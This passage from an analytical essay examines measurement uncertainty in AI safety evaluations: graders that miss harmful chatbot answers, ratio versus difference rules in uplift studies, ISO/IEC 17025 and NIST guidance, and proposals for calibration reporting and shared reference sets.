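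This estimate assumes that the two methods miss harmful answers for unrelated reasons. If both mainly catch the obvious ones, their findings will overlap more than the estimate assumes, and 900 will be too low. The software also finds only wrong doses, which physicians may notice more often than other faults. Using several different kinds of reference is still better than repeating one, but agreement between them is weaker evidence when they detect the same kinds of harm.

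### Claims that compare two systems

Comparisons can remain valid when the absolute figures are wrong. Suppose the grader flags 3% of one chatbot's answers as harmful and 4% of another's. If the experts miss the same share of harmful answers from both, the first chatbot's true rate is a quarter lower than the second's. The service can then choose the safer chatbot without knowing what share the experts miss.

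But the experts may not miss the same share of harmful answers from both chatbots. If the first chatbot writes more fluently, its harmful answers may be harder to notice. If the experts miss 10% of the second chatbot's harmful answers and 40% of the first's, the true rates are 4.4% for the second and 5.0% for the first, so the first is more dangerous. If they still miss 10% of the second's, the order reverses once they miss about a third of the first's. A developer comparing a new model with a much older one should take this possibility seriously.

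Whether a safety decision uses a ratio or a difference also matters. Uplift studies measure how much an AI system helps with a task by comparing people who have the system with people who don't. Suppose 20% of people with the system succeed and 10% of those without it do, but the experts miss 40% of the successes in both groups. The measured rates are then 12% and 6%. People with the system still appear to succeed twice as often, but the measured difference is 6 points instead of 10, so the system would wrongly pass a rule that allows an increase of up to 8 points.

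Such studies are becoming more important for safety decisions. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invites comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to them ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

Some safety decisions require only a comparison. A health service might require that a new chatbot be no more harmful than the telephone advice line it replaces, with the same experts grading both. This is reasonable if the advice line is acceptably safe and the experts are as good at spotting the chatbot's mistakes as the advice line's. A rule that compares each version only with the previous one is riskier. If it allows each update to add 0.3 percentage points to the harmful rate, ten updates can add 3 points.

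### What official texts ask for

The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, allows a laboratory to use another appropriate reference when a link to SI units is technically impossible. This can be a certified reference material, or a specified method or consensus standard that is clearly described, accepted as fit for its purpose and supported by suitable comparisons. A panel of physicians with an agreed rubric might therefore qualify as a reference.

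The laboratory still has to include the reference's uncertainty in the uncertainty of its result. If the test method makes rigorous evaluation impossible, the laboratory has to estimate the uncertainty from theory or experience. If it declares that something meets a limit, it must also document its decision rule, taking into account the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting it. The health service's 3%, whose only stated uncertainty is a sampling error of 0.1 points, would not meet these requirements.

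Guidance for AI evaluation is less demanding. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a July 2026 guide to automated evaluation for third-party evaluators. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The guide recommends that evaluators validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, check the grader for bias, and report results with standard errors or intervals. It does not call for the uncertainty of the human judgments.

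The omission is striking because the guide says that human baselines (people's scores on the same tasks) should be statistically robust. It suggests using several graders, measuring their agreement and applying prediction-powered inference, but that last method doesn't correct errors in the human labels.

The Network does not present this as a complete method for deciding whether a system is safe. The guide mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes both the interpretation of results and tests of how models tend to behave. It recommends automated evaluation as a complement to other methods, for example as a screening tool alongside periodic human review. A developer who cites the guide to support a claim such as "fewer than 5% of answers are harmful" would be using it outside its stated scope.

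The Network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that NIST released on 30 January 2026. In it, NIST calls the practices preliminary and says that automated benchmark evaluations cannot meet every objective. Comments closed on 31 March, but NIST does not seem to have replaced the draft with a final version. The guide still links to the draft, and NIST's list of AI news in early December shows no final version.

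One of the draft's practices is titled "Report Qualified Claims". The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argues that such guidance should consider readers without technical training, since evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer who reads "3% ± 0.1" will probably assume that the 0.1 covers every important source of error.

NIST has also addressed uncertainty more directly in AI 800-3, released in February 2026, which uses statistical models to estimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores, with data from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Those benchmarks have answer keys, so the work does not show how to handle experts who miss harmful answers. In the report on its ARIA pilot evaluation, NIST lists methods for capturing measurement uncertainty and carrying it through to the final result as still in development.

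### What a calibration report could contain

Many evaluators do not yet perform even the validation that the Network recommends. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used an automated grader. Only 14 of those 61 had validated the grader against human judgments.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports a fairly careful check. The researchers reviewed a random 20% of their graded results (272 items) by hand, confirmed 261 of the grader's verdicts (96%), and released the full sheet for others to inspect. The 96% measures how often the reviewers accepted the grader's verdict, which may differ from how often the reviewers were right. If they saw each verdict before forming their own view, they may have deferred to it.

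Experts' confidence ratings do not fill this gap. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a human annotator checked 200 responses and was highly confident about 199 of them, so the ratings could not identify the ambiguous cases. The paper states that this validation does not establish that the labels are free of errors. It also treats agreement between its two automated methods only as corroboration and reports their results separately.

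The health service could add the missing information by reporting that its grader flagged 3.0% of 20,000 answers, with a sampling error of 0.1 percentage points, and that the true rate is below 5% only if the experts miss no more than about 36% of harmful answers. Readers could then judge whether that condition is plausible. Anyone who later measured how many harmful answers the experts miss could update the conclusion without regrading the answers.

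*Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) proposes stricter rules for studies that plant known errors. Chang and Zhu examined records from a private project that creates artificial patient-care notes in Japanese and plants errors in some of them. Reviewers had confirmed 22 of 31 planted errors, rejected 9, and added 79 errors of their own. The project's software could turn these counts into a precision of 0.71 (the share of flagged errors that are real) and a recall of 0.22 (the share of real errors that the grader finds). But the records contained no separate output from a grader, so the scores described only the planted errors and the reviewers' decisions, and would have been the same for any grader.

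To prevent this, Chang and Zhu would keep separate records of the planted errors, the grader's findings, the reviewers' rulings and any further errors that reviewers discover. They would report precision or recall only under these conditions:

1. The grader's own findings are on record, along with the exact version that produced them.
2. The grader could not see which errors were planted.
3. Reviewers have ruled on every finding that counts toward the score.
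4. Reviewers have searched for missed errors by a documented procedure.
5. The test items are fixed and played no part in tuning the grader's instructions.
6. The rule for matching the grader's findings to the reviewers' is fixed and documented.

If any condition fails, the report should read "not identifiable". The project's software instead returned a perfect 1.0 when the denominator was zero.

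These rules come from one case study by two people at one company, but they address a weakness in how teams report calibration. Teams that follow them still need a reference, because estimated recall will be too high if the reviewers' search misses the same errors as the grader. Chang and Zhu also show how to report missing rulings. Reviewers had not ruled on 38 of the project's 69 planted errors, so Chang and Zhu report that the share reviewers would confirm could be anywhere from 32% to 87%, and they state that this range is not a confidence interval.

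### Who could maintain shared references

Most developers can't spend years on checks for each chatbot, so a shared set of carefully checked answers would be useful. Someone would have to fund it, protect it and replace it as chatbots change. Song and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation materials secure and maintaining them over time, so that developers have fewer chances to game them. They suggest that, ideally, an evaluator would have no direct access to a model's parameters, and the model's developer would not know exactly which tests the evaluator runs.

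A public measurement institute is an obvious candidate for the top of a grader's calibration chain. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. NIST already maintains physical references, and it doesn't sell the models it tests. But its programme would have to cover open-ended answers, with stated uncertainties for their grades, before it could fill that role.

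Companies can also build references in partnership with a government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale and NIST's AI centre meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. A company may be able to recruit specialists faster than a public institute can. But Scale also does business with AI developers, so outsiders would want another body to check the grades.

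Keeping a reference set secret stops developers from training on it, but doesn't make its grades correct. The Network's members could test the grades by having each member's panel grade the same answers independently, much as mass laboratories compare their kilograms. If the share of answers flagged in a set of 20,000 ranged from 2.5% to 4% across panels, a claimed uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points would be indefensible. Close agreement would be less informative, because all the panels might miss the same harmful answers.

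The members could look for those shared misses by dividing the week-long checks among themselves. Ten teams could complete 150 in 15 weeks. They would learn how often the panels miss harmful answers in the shared set, and a health service could use that figure to set its guard band. The service would still have to show that experts are about as likely to miss harmful answers from its own chatbot as they are to miss those in the shared set.
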